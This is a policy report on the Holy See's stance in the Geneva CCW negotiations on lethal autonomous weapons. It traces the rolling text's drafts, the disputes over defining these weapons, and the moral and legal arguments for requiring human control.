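# The Holy See's position on the rolling text and the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons

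## The Geneva negotiations and the Holy See's part in them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and from August 2024 they worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church and a subject of international law in its own right, has taken part since the first meeting. It wants a legally binding treaty and, until there is one, a halt to developing and using these weapons. How far the rolling text goes towards meeting these demands depends on which weapons it covers, what it requires of the people who use them, and which systems it would ban rather than regulate.

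### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW deals with conventional weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or that strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties, formally "High Contracting Parties", include all the major military powers. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the talks on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to diplomats in New York in May 2025, he called the major powers' membership an important difference from some other weapons treaties.

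The convention itself contains general provisions, and its five protocols contain the specific rules. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol. If a majority of the parties, including at least eighteen, agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference to negotiate it. The parties can also consider a proposal at their periodic review conferences. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it.

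Any party to the CCW can block a protocol, even though it would be free not to join it, because CCW meetings decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. Laura Varella (2024) complained in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, an editorial for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, that consensus there "is interpreted as a veto power". For example, she reports that at the August 2024 session Russia proposed deleting a sentence from the draft that required the effects of LAWS to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", and the United States argued that existing law required none of those things. The sentence was no longer in the draft by December 2025.

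Procedure gives states the same leverage. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), Russia agreed at the opening of the March 2025 session to confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would stay within their field of competence and not accuse any state.

In den Bosch argued in New York that a slower agreement supported by every state was worth more than a quick one with little support among the militarily significant states. Varella proposed instead taking the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can vote to start negotiations. That would probably produce a stronger text sooner, but the states building the weapons might not sign it.

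### The Holy See's standing

That choice of forum affects how much formal power the Holy See has. It has been a full party to the CCW since it acceded in 1997, so under the consensus rule it could in principle block a text, just as the United States or Russia could. It did not block the experts' report, which went through in September 2026. At the UN it is a permanent observer and, as CathNews (2023) noted, has no vote. It could therefore speak but not vote in the General Assembly, although a treaty conference set up by the Assembly could admit it on equal terms.

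The Holy See's interest in autonomous weapons predates the rolling text. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation (2021) collected the early documents: a statement by Archbishop Silvano Tomasi to the first informal meeting of experts on 13 May 2014, a paper on ethical questions from April 2015, and a working paper of April 2016 on the case for prohibition. The Holy See produced another working paper for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Most of the later statements come from Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, or from its separate mission in New York.

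### From the 2023 mandate to the 2026 report

The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons in 2016, and it first met in 2017. Any party may attend. At their 2023 meeting the parties gave it a three-year mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase, which was necessary for agreement, left open whether the elements would end up in a binding protocol, a political declaration or something else, and in den Bosch told the New York meeting that the Group did not have the authority to agree on a legally binding instrument. The Group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, and preferably to finish before the end of 2025. It had ten meeting days a year.

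At the first session under this mandate, in March 2024, delegations worked from a summary of proposals. The rolling text arrived at the second, on 26–30 August. The chair offered it on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" (in den Bosch, 2024, *Chair's summary*). It contained a short description of LAWS, followed by prohibitions, limits on use, and measures for testing and legal review. The prohibitions were for systems that nobody could use lawfully and the limits were for the rest. Delegates call this division the "two-tier approach", and it found broad support. They agreed less on the description. Delegations went through four versions of it in five days, and on the last day several asked to go back to the second.

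The next full version, dated 26 November 2024, had five sections, which delegates came to call "boxes". Varella (2025), in *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm*, reported that diplomats from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland had taken over the discussion of all but the first. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists new wording for the first three boxes during the March 2025 session, a complete revision on 12 May, and two more drafts of Box I on 3 and 4 September. The May revision introduced the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which became the draft's standard for the human role.

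The negotiations did not finish in 2025, despite hopes that they would. The parties' annual meeting that year lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*; delegations skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026. A further version of the text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is dated 18 December. Its preamble describes the wording as a provisional consensus intended to advance the work.

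In den Bosch took that version to states and organisations outside the convention in an online consultation on 28 January 2026, which Ray Acheson (2026) described for Reaching Critical Will in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. After a session in March, In den Bosch circulated another revision on 5 June, without boxes, and put that text into a draft final report on 7 July. More suggestions followed on 11 August. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records him setting out this sequence when he opened the last session on 31 August and reminding delegates that they had the room for only thirty more hours.

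Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the Group reached consensus during the night of Friday 4 September. The following week, in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference and called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria's delegate said that the level of ambition had remained "quite below our expectations", that important paragraphs had disappeared, and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but said it still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Governments had accepted the text while still disagreeing about whether any new law should follow from it.

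The report recommends that the Review Conference of 16–20 November 2026 endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the Group's work might continue.

The record of that September meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is an unofficial online transcript produced by speech-recognition software. In it, "LAWS" appears as "laws" and the Chair's name is spelled half a dozen ways, so the exact wording deserves some caution.

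The rolling text has gone through many drafts, so a quotation from it is hard to interpret without a date. In August 2024, for instance, Balestrero commented on the phrase "appropriate control", which the Chair later replaced.

### The five boxes and the law behind them

The December 2025 version is the last of the year-end drafts and still has the boxes. They cover the following:

- Box I, the characterisation: a working description of LAWS, which decides what the other boxes apply to. Its scope was in dispute from the first day.
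- Box II, the application of international humanitarian law (IHL): the law of armed conflict applies in full to these weapons, and its duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, never on machines.
- Box III, prohibitions and regulations: the systems and uses that are off limits, and the human control and operating limits for everything else.
- Box IV, further measures: legal reviews, testing, training and steps against bias, before deployment and through the life of the system.
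- Box V, responsibility and accountability: people and states answer for decisions about LAWS, and states must have ways to investigate incidents.

Boxes II and III are based on international humanitarian law (IHL). Box III names three IHL rules without defining them, all much older than the debate about autonomous weapons.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A gun crew may fire on an enemy tank but not on a civilian bus behind it.

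Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Flattening an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof would break this rule. The law provides no scale for comparing the two, which is one reason so much of the argument in Geneva concerns human judgement.

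Under the principle of precaution, those who plan or carry out an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. If an air force can bomb a munitions factory at night, after the workers have gone home, and loses nothing by waiting, it should wait.

### The Holy See's interventions, 2023–2026

The record of what the Holy See has contributed is patchy. The UN posts a statement on the page of a GGE session only if the delegation hands it in, and from March 2025 the Chair asked delegations to drop general statements and speak to the draft. Short remarks from the floor may therefore have left no text. The known interventions, with two gaps worth recording, are these:

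- March and May 2023, Geneva. The GGE met on 6–10 March and 15–19 May, on the dates that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists. No Holy See statement to either session has come to light, which is weak evidence that it made none.
- 26 September 2023, New York. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, addressed the General Assembly. CathNews and The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules for* (2023) quoted from the speech.
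- Autumn 2023, New York. The delegation spoke in the general debate of the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The text survives as the Holy See's *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee*.
- 24 October 2023, New York. It spoke again in the same committee, this time on conventional weapons as a whole; the text is the Holy See's *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2023).
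- March 2024, Geneva. Balestrero made a statement to the GGE's first session of the year. Francesca Merlo (2024), in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, reported it for Vatican News on 4 March with quotations, but no full text has turned up.
- 3 April 2024, New York. The delegation addressed a working group of the UN Disarmament Commission on new technologies in general. The text is the Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024).
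- Spring 2024. The Secretary-General asked member and observer states for their views on LAWS. His report of 1 July, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), or A/79/88, has a single entry under observer states, from the State of Palestine, and none from the Holy See. It reproduces only replies that arrived by 25 May. UNODA undertook to post later ones online, so a late reply is possible.
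- 14 June 2024, Borgo Egnazia, Italy. Pope Francis spoke to the G7 leaders about artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons included. Balestrero quoted the address in Geneva that summer.
- 26 August 2024, Geneva. Balestrero spoke in the general exchange of views at the GGE's second session, the one that introduced the rolling text. The full text survives: Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*.
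- Autumn 2024, New York. Two undated texts survive, both addressed to a "Madam Chair" and probably for the First Committee. One Holy See statement also deals with cyberattacks. The other Holy See statement looks ahead to a landmine conference in Siem Reap that November, which places it in 2024.
- 12 and 13 May 2025, New York. The General Assembly held informal consultations on LAWS. The speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) include an unnamed Holy See delegate on each day, apparently in the sessions on humanitarian and on ethical considerations.
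- 22 May 2025, New York. The Holy See (2025) made a statement on the protection of civilians, addressed to a "Mr. President" and so probably to the Security Council. The text survives.
- February 2026, Geneva. The Holy See spoke at the high-level segment of the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN-linked forum. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reported the statement.
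- November 2026, Geneva. The Holy See submitted a working paper on LAWS to the Seventh Review Conference. Its Geneva mission has published the text, to which Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* links.

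## Which weapons the text should cover

Since the other four boxes depend on Box I, delegations argued over it almost word by word.

### The wording of 2025 and 2026

Box I of the GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025 is a single sentence with three sub-paragraphs. It opens with a limit to "the scope of the application of the CCW", in square brackets, which usually mark words that delegations have not agreed on. The United States had asked for such an opening on 3 March 2025 because, according to the United Nations transcript, some delegations feared that the instrument would end up regulating domestic law enforcement.

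A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The parts can be in different places as long as they work as one system. In the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), Brazil gave the example of close-in weapon systems on ships, which depend on the ship's radar.

The definition covers a weapon system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" "without intervention by a human operator ...". Engaging a target means attacking it, and the "and" means that a system must be able to perform all three functions to be covered. People always intervene at some point, if only to build and launch the weapon, so the phrase "in the execution of these tasks" limits the test to the time when the system is finding and attacking its target.

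Under sub-paragraph A, a system still counts if an operator has set the target's parameters, for instance by loading a description of a type of tank. Under B, it still counts if its users can employ it just to injure people or wreck objects. C allows later changes, including the exclusion of whole types of system.

Paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report took the place of Box I. Its main sentence follows the same order but alters most of the phrases:

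| December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "functionally integrated combination" | "combination" of parts "operating together" |
| "can identify, select, and engage" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
| no mention of death | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human being operating the system" |

Aurel Sari examined the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). On Sari's reading, the old wording had excluded equipment that a weapon could do without, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording conveyed the same meaning and avoided terms that they might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. In a network of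 sensors, computers and launchers, the device that spots the target in one attack may only confirm it in the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance what "the system" consists of. On a literal reading, a sensor might count as part of the system merely because it could feed data into such an attack. States might then have to put it through the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

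The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, addressed most of the concern that the words about loss of life would seriously narrow the text's coverage. On the last day of the talks, according to the United Nations transcript, he read into the record an understanding that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The system's design purpose and primary function do not matter, and the Group had considered proposals framed in those terms and not adopted them. A drone built to destroy radars should therefore be covered if it can also kill the crew. However, this understanding is the Chair's interpretation and is not in the paragraph itself, so a state that dislikes it could dispute its weight in a later negotiation.

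### The Holy See's approach: functions before definitions

In the Holy See's statement of 26 August 2024, Balestrero backed the Chair's approach of analysing the "potential functions and technological aspects" of autonomous weapons. The next step was to identify the systems that are "wholly or partially incompatible with IHL" and with other existing obligations. That would help to characterise the weapons under discussion, so that prohibitions and restrictions could follow, "while taking into account broader ethical considerations".

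Russia, by contrast, told the March 2025 session that without a clear understanding of the subject it would be extremely hard to agree on anything else. Turkey wanted broad agreement on the definition before anyone ruled out particular capabilities. Both would define the weapons first and then consider how the law applies to them, whereas Balestrero uses the legal argument to help decide which weapons the definition covers. That would make it hard to leave out a weapon on a point of drafting if it plainly could not comply with the law.

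The approach is circular, though, because delegations need at least a rough idea of which weapons to examine before they can find the incompatible ones. They would also have to agree on what IHL forbids, and they don't. The United States said in March 2025 that LAWS already exist and are not illegal, but that they call for different measures to implement the law. A characterisation based only on unlawful systems would miss the weapons the United States had in mind. The word "partially" may solve this problem if it refers to weapons that people can use lawfully in some settings but not in others. That seems the most natural reading, but Balestrero did not say so explicitly.

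Switzerland and Austria took a middle position. They wanted a broad Box I that only defined the subject, leaving distinctions between weapons to the later boxes. Austria pointed out that a weapon could fall under the characterisation and still comply with all the rules. The Holy See could accept this approach because a broad Box I would leave many weapons open to its legal and ethical analysis.

The Holy See spoke on Box I on the morning of 3 March 2025, when its delegate repeated the August 2024 formula almost unchanged, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate also described autonomous weapons as "capable of identifying and attacking targets without direct human intervention". This description omits "lethal" and "select" and includes "direct", which was not in the Chair's draft. The delegate used it to introduce an ethical concern, not as a drafting proposal, and took no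 side on the wording of Box I. The changes that the Holy See requested concerned the prohibitions. It did not return to Box I that afternoon, and it is unclear whether it did so in the September session.

### The drafting disputes of March 2025

More than forty delegations spoke about Box I that day. The draft they discussed covered systems able to "identify and/or select and engage a target" without intervention by a "human user".

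The longest argument was about whether to keep the word "lethal". Russia, China, India, Israel, Singapore, Japan, France and the United States wanted to keep it, mainly because it was in the Group's mandate. Israel added that dropping it would pull the Group into law enforcement. India wanted the word to cover only systems both designed for a lethal effect and used to produce one. Austria and the Philippines distrusted any test based on design, which they said had opened a loophole in an earlier CCW protocol. A state could say that it had designed its weapon for something else, and others would have to prove otherwise.

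Brazil, Mexico, Austria, Sierra Leone and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would have preferred to drop the word "lethal". They argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) protects people from injury as well as death, and also protects objects. In *Box I* (2025), a statement to the September session, Elizabeth Minor argued for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not one of its characteristics.

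Neither side could prevail under the consensus rule, so they turned to an explanatory paragraph. The ICRC proposed that "lethal" should cover the ability to injure or kill people, or to damage, destroy or neutralise objects. Russia objected that this was the same as deleting the word. It had a point, because it is hard to think of a weapon that does none of those things. The United States worried that "neutralise" would include electronic and cyber operations. Its own version defined lethal force as force capable of causing death, and added that a system still counts if it can be used merely to injure people or destroy objects. Sub-paragraph B in the December text is close to that second part. The word "lethal" therefore stayed in the text but excludes much less. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the similar clarification in the draft before the September session, but still asked for the word to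 be removed once treaty negotiations begin.

Delegations also disagreed about whether a system must perform all three functions. The United States, Israel, India, China, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Greece and Canada said it must. Singapore argued that if a person still has to pick the particular target, or check whether it is friend or foe, the weapon is not autonomous. Brazil, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland, Norway, the Philippines and the ICRC wanted to keep "and/or". Austria feared that a state could put the functions into separate devices and so avoid regulation altogether.

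Much of this disagreement came from two meanings of "identify". According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC explained in the afternoon that identifying means settling on a general target profile, or a list of possible targets, to put into the system, while selecting means matching a specific person or object against that profile. A human may well do the identifying in this sense, but the ICRC still wanted the instrument to cover such a weapon because no human picks the actual victim. The United States used "identify" to mean the system's capacity to perceive something as a possible target, without which it could neither select nor attack. If the text covered only weapons that "identify" targets themselves, it would leave out many weapons under the ICRC's definition but hardly any under the American one. The December text has the "and" that the United States wanted, and sub-paragraph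 A goes a long way towards meeting the ICRC's concern.

The remaining dispute was over the word "further". Germany, France, Italy, Finland, Bulgaria and the European Union preferred "without further intervention". France reasoned that a person must first activate the weapon and set the limits within which it works, and that only "further" made this clear. Germany warned that omitting the word would restrict the text to fully autonomous weapons, "rendering the two-stage approach meaningless". If any earlier human act takes a weapon out of Box I, only weapons that nobody controls at all are left. Those are the candidates for a ban, so the second tier would have nothing to regulate. But this warning is hard to reconcile with Germany's own description of a LAWS as a weapon "completely removed from human control" and operating outside a responsible chain of command, which also sounds like the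 banned tier alone.

Ireland, backed by Chile, El Salvador and several others, wanted to add a different word, "meaningful", before "intervention". They feared that a token human act, such as approving whatever the machine proposes, would otherwise be enough to take a weapon out of Box I. The United States replied that each government would then decide for itself what was meaningful, and nobody would know which systems the text covered. Neither "further" nor "meaningful" appears in the main sentence of the December 2025 or September 2026 version. In the December version, sub-paragraph A partly serves the purpose of "further" by stating explicitly that setting the target's parameters beforehand does not take a system out of Box I.

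### Three test cases

Small changes in wording greatly affect how the text applies to particular weapons. The Holy See's delegates did not discuss any of the three weapons below in their statements of August 2024 and March 2025, so the questions its approach would raise about them are this report's analysis.

Israel's example was a missile with homing guidance. A person launches it towards a specific target, and it uses a certain signal to pinpoint that target on the way. Such munitions have existed for decades. Israel argued that the missile would be a LAWS under "identify and/or select", because it identifies and engages the target, but not under "identify and select", because a human selected the target. The ICRC thought selection was required under either wording, which would have excluded the missile from the start. A functional approach would instead be based on how reliably the seeker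 stays with the chosen target and what it does if it loses the signal. A missile that seldom strays would raise few legal problems of its own.

The case changes if the missile can also search for targets. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States described a missile that recognises enemy tanks. The American military classes it as semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a specific tank, but as autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank for itself. The 2026 wording is hard to reconcile with this distinction, because a missile that "is capable of" finding its own target still has that capability when an operator fires it at a specific tank.

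Loitering munitions work in the second way, circling over an area until they find something that matches a target type set in advance. Brazil feared that requiring all three functions would exclude almost all existing ones, since a person can be said to have done the identifying. At least on the ICRC's meaning of "identify", using "and" rather than "or" in the text does exclude them, but sub-paragraph A brings them back into scope.

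The final report also records In den Bosch's understanding, which distinguishes a class of targets, within which the system decides what to attack, from a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The text would therefore cover a munition sent to attack any tank in a valley, but apparently not one sent to attack a column that a commander has already spotted, even if the machine chooses which tank in the column to hit. The Holy See's approach would give less weight to how the weapon is classified and more to the circumstances of its use, such as whether the sensor can tell a tank from a tractor, how long the munition will search, and who might enter the area meanwhile. Depending on these circumstances, the same munition could be compatible with IHL over an empty desert and incompatible with it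 over a town, which is presumably the sort of case "partially" was meant for.

An anti-personnel mine is harder to classify. It attacks without an operator, but a person sets it off. Under India's proposed wording, "without human intervention", someone could argue that the victim intervenes by stepping on the mine. France suggested limiting the phrase to intervention "within the chain of command and control", and said this would settle the question of activation by a victim. The word "operator" has much the same effect, since nobody would call the victim an operator. To be covered, the mine must still "identify" and "select", and a pressure plate does so only if reacting to a certain weight is enough.

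The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states not to narrow paragraph 25. It also proposed a ban on LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That describes how a mine works, but the ban would apply only to LAWS, so a simple mine would first have to qualify as LAWS under paragraph 25. A functional approach would treat the fuse's inability to tell a soldier from a child as a conflict with the rule of distinction, whether or not the mine "selects" anything. The drawback is that the talks would then cover a weapon that other treaties already regulate, and China had asked in March 2025 to leave such weapons out.

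## What human control must require

The Holy See's demand for human control comes from a moral argument that its diplomats have presented in pieces over several years. Put together, it runs:

1. Using force lawfully and ethically takes moral judgement.
2. Machines only produce algorithmic choices, whereas people can make decisions that weigh values and duties.
3. A machine cannot bear responsibility for a death.
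4. So a person must make the decision to kill.

Two separate arguments support requiring human control, and refuting one does not refute the other. The first is that if lawful killing requires moral judgement and machines have none, a person must supply it. The second is that if somebody must answer for a death and a machine cannot, a person must be in a position to answer for it.

### Lawful force and moral judgement

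In August 2021 the Holy See's envoy John Putzer told UN delegates that distinction, proportionality and precaution require a timely understanding of situations that are "hardly programmable", as The National (2021) reported. The working paper of November 2026 similarly describes distinction and proportionality as requiring unique and irreplaceable human virtues, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

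Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge that both enemy supply trucks and local villagers use. Sensors can count the trucks and estimate how many people are nearby. But the law has no formula for weighing a day's delay to the enemy against a villager's life, so somebody has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

In *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales holds that the possible benefits of autonomous weapons do not override the need for human supervision. The bishops allow that these weapons may be more precise, cause fewer civilian casualties and reduce the role of fear or vengeance. They therefore accept part of the usual objection to requiring human control, which is that machines might follow the law more reliably than soldiers because they lack these emotions.

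The Holy See's own texts contain two replies. In 2021, Catholic Review reported, it warned that self-learning weapons will always be somewhat unpredictable and might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants to maximise efficiency. This is a reasonable worry about some systems, but it weakens as testing improves and hardly applies to a weapon with a fixed list of target types. The other reply, from Putzer, was that "the end does not justify the means". Better machines cannot refute that, but if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, insisting on human decisions would mean more civilian deaths.

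Part of the objection has a better answer, which doesn't depend on any religious view of human beings. Engineers can test whether software distinguishes a tank from a tractor, because they can check what the vehicle was. They have no comparable way to check a judgment about proportionality, on which reasonable commanders disagree. So it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to judge proportionality "more reliably" than a person.

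Catholics disagree about military AI too. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes his Catholicism and another of his identities as being on "opposite sides of a moral and spiritual battlefield". A Catholic can want armed forces to use AI responsibly without believing that machines have consciences. They could accept that only people are responsible, and conclude that responsible people should use the more accurate weapon.

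The Holy See's position leaves some room for technical support. According to InfoVaticana's summary of the 2026 paper, calling for the technology to be disarmed is not opposition to progress. PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) reports that the paper also requires technical support to remain subordinate to human judgement. Software that helps an officer see who is in a building could meet that requirement. The disagreement is therefore mainly about letting the machine then carry out the attack.

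### Choices and decisions

The August 2024 statement gives the fullest version of the claim that machines cannot supply moral judgement. In it, Balestrero said that the human capacity for moral judgement "cannot be replicated by any set of algorithms, no matter how complex", citing the Holy See's 2021 working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Another 2021 version of the claim, in National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*, adds that nobody can program this capacity into a machine.

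Balestrero then borrowed a distinction from Pope Francis's address to the G7 between machines, which produce "technical algorithmic choices", and people, who also choose but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". For Francis, a decision is a more strategic element of a choice and demands a practical evaluation. An ethical decision considers an action's outcomes, the values at stake and the duties that follow from those values.

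For example, software might compare ten vehicles and pick the one most likely to be a rocket launcher. This is a choice, because the software uses a rule to rank a set of options. An officer who decides whether to fire can consider what the ranking leaves out, such as whether the launcher is parked beside a clinic, whether its crew is trying to surrender, or whether the attack still serves any purpose.

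An engineer could reply that these are just more inputs. The software could check for clinics and white flags, and its designers could give each value and duty a weight. The engineer could then ask what would be missing if the software's answers matched those of a conscientious officer.

Speaking for the Holy See in December 2021, Putzer said that autonomous weapons could never "understand" the meaning of their actions (Zengarini, 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*). The 2026 paper makes a similar argument, that machines can only calculate, whereas moral judgement also involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as persons (Payne, 2026, *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*).

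This is a claim about what machines are, so no test of their performance could disprove it, however much the technology improves. For the same reason, it is less persuasive to a government that cares only about results. Such a government might still accept the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown that a machine can weigh these things well enough. That would support a rule for now, though perhaps not a permanent one.

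Recognising others as persons also involves human dignity, which Balestrero wanted at the core of the talks. Payne reports that the 2026 paper criticises AI for making war more impersonal, partly by reducing victims to data. The idea is intuitive but hard to define. The ICRC's 2018 blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* raises the question of what it means for these weapons to be incompatible with dignity. It discusses a version of this argument by Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who draw on the Kantian principle that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object.

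An artillery shell doesn't recognise its victims any more than an autonomous weapon does, and the gunner may be twenty kilometres away and know nothing about them. The Holy See is consistent in that its objection applies to distance as well as to autonomy. In its New York statement of April 2024, it quoted a complaint that remote-control systems had already "led to a lessened perception of the devastation" that such weapons cause. Artillery differs from an autonomous weapon because a person decides to fire at that place and time, so the dignity argument still needs to explain which decisions people must make.

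### Responsibility and the commander's decision

Balestrero said that autonomous weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities". According to Crux, another Holy See representative told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, moral judgement disappears and so does "the burden of responsibility". Few delegations would dispute the basic point, since Box II of the rolling text already places legal duties on people and states, not on machines.

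No text of the Holy See's statement of 13 May 2025 has been found. But nine days later, also in New York, the Holy See described meaningful human control over life and death as "not only a matter of legal accountability, but also a moral responsibility". The difference matters because a government can always name an officer as legally liable, even one who had no control because they could not have known what the weapon would do.

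The main objection is that the commander who deploys the weapon has already made the decision. It is a serious objection because one can raise it and still accept everything the Holy See says about machines. According to a US Department of Defense briefing paper of March 2026, which Craig Hesketh quotes in ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, people can exercise judgement over lethal force without operating the weapon by hand, as long as they help to decide how, when, where and why to use it. On this view, a commander who sends a loitering munition to destroy tanks in a valley has weighed the risks and answers for the result.

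One reply comes from Pope Francis, whom Balestrero quoted as saying, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." If the machine picks which person dies, it breaks this rule, however careful the commander's earlier decision was. The rule is less clear about a weapon that picks a tank with people inside, a case Balestrero did not discuss.

Another reply draws on Putzer's 2021 argument that only humans can see the results of their actions and understand the connections between cause and effect. A commander's decision can therefore cover only what the commander could reasonably foresee. A half-hour mission over an empty valley is fairly predictable, but a three-day mission over a border town is not. In a more extreme case from the 2026 paper, quoted by Catholic Culture, "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause a rapid and uncontrollable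 escalation that neither side's commanders would have decided on. The Holy See has not said how long a mission may last or how wide an area it may cover, but its argument implies that an earlier decision justifies less as the mission grows longer or wider.

A related objection is that control should be judged over the weapon's whole life cycle, including design, testing, legal review and training. A well-tested weapon with built-in limits might be under better control than one with an exhausted operator at a button. The Holy See partly agrees, since Putzer said the human person must guide research and development as well as use. However, an engineer who sets a recognition threshold cannot know who will be standing beside the target years later. Good design helps a commander foresee what the weapon will do, but someone still has to judge each attack.

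### The conditions for control

For a person's decision to carry this moral weight, the person must understand the system well enough to know what they are authorising. They must be able to foresee its effects in order to weigh them, and they need enough time and information to do so. They must also be able to intervene if the situation changes, and they must answer for the result.

The Holy See's recent language supports several of these five conditions, though it has not published them as a list. The 2026 paper calls for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", in the English wording of Angelus News' *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). "Self-aware" is an odd word for control, and "consciente" in Payne's Portuguese text fits better because it can also mean aware of what one is doing. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*,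 reported that Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, used the clearer word "informed" on 30 October 2026, when he called for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight".

| Condition | What the Holy See or the Pope has stated | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Oversight must be "informed", in Leo's words in Silverman | The person knows how the weapon recognises targets and when it tends to fail |
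| Foresight | Leo values a reliable system above a powerful one with consequences that people cannot adequately foresee | Nobody may launch a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee |
| Time and information | Speed must not be the overriding criterion for irreversible decisions, as PCh24.pl reports | A minimum time, or particular information, for each attack |
| Intervention | The weapon must never be able to contradict its human authority's purpose, as Zengarini reports | A person can call off an attack after launch |
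| Responsibility | Specific people must answer for the decisions, as PCh24.pl reports | How to divide responsibility between operator and commander |

The inference about intervention is the weakest. A weapon could operate exactly as its commander intended and still be impossible to recall. If a school bus then drove up to the target, continuing the attack would not violate anyone's instructions, but nobody who saw the bus could stop it. This may matter little when the flight is short, as with an ordinary shell, but it matters a lot for a munition that circles for hours.

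### Competing phrases for control

The Holy See's best-known formula is "adequate, meaningful and consistent" supervision, though its April 2024 statement uses "oversight" instead. Putzer explained the three words in December 2021, as Zengarini reported. He said that only "adequate" supervision can preserve ethical principles and ensure compliance with IHL. "Meaningful" supervision implies that the human person guides the research, development and use of weapons even where no specific regulation exists. Putzer invoked the Martens Clause, a long-standing treaty provision under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in such gaps. "Consistent" supervision means that the weapon could at no time "contradict what the human authority has prescribed" as the main purpose or result.

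The rolling text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Including both terms is a clear advantage for the Holy See, because a state could claim to have exercised judgement simply by approving a launch, whereas "control" suggests some continuing influence over what happens. But "context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary with the circumstances, and the state using the weapon will usually be the first to decide what is appropriate.

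Safeguards can sensibly vary, since a crew defending a ship on the open sea does not need the same ones as a unit attacking a city. But a standard that varies needs a minimum, and the Holy See's formula is closer to providing one because its requirement that the weapon never contradict its human authority applies everywhere.

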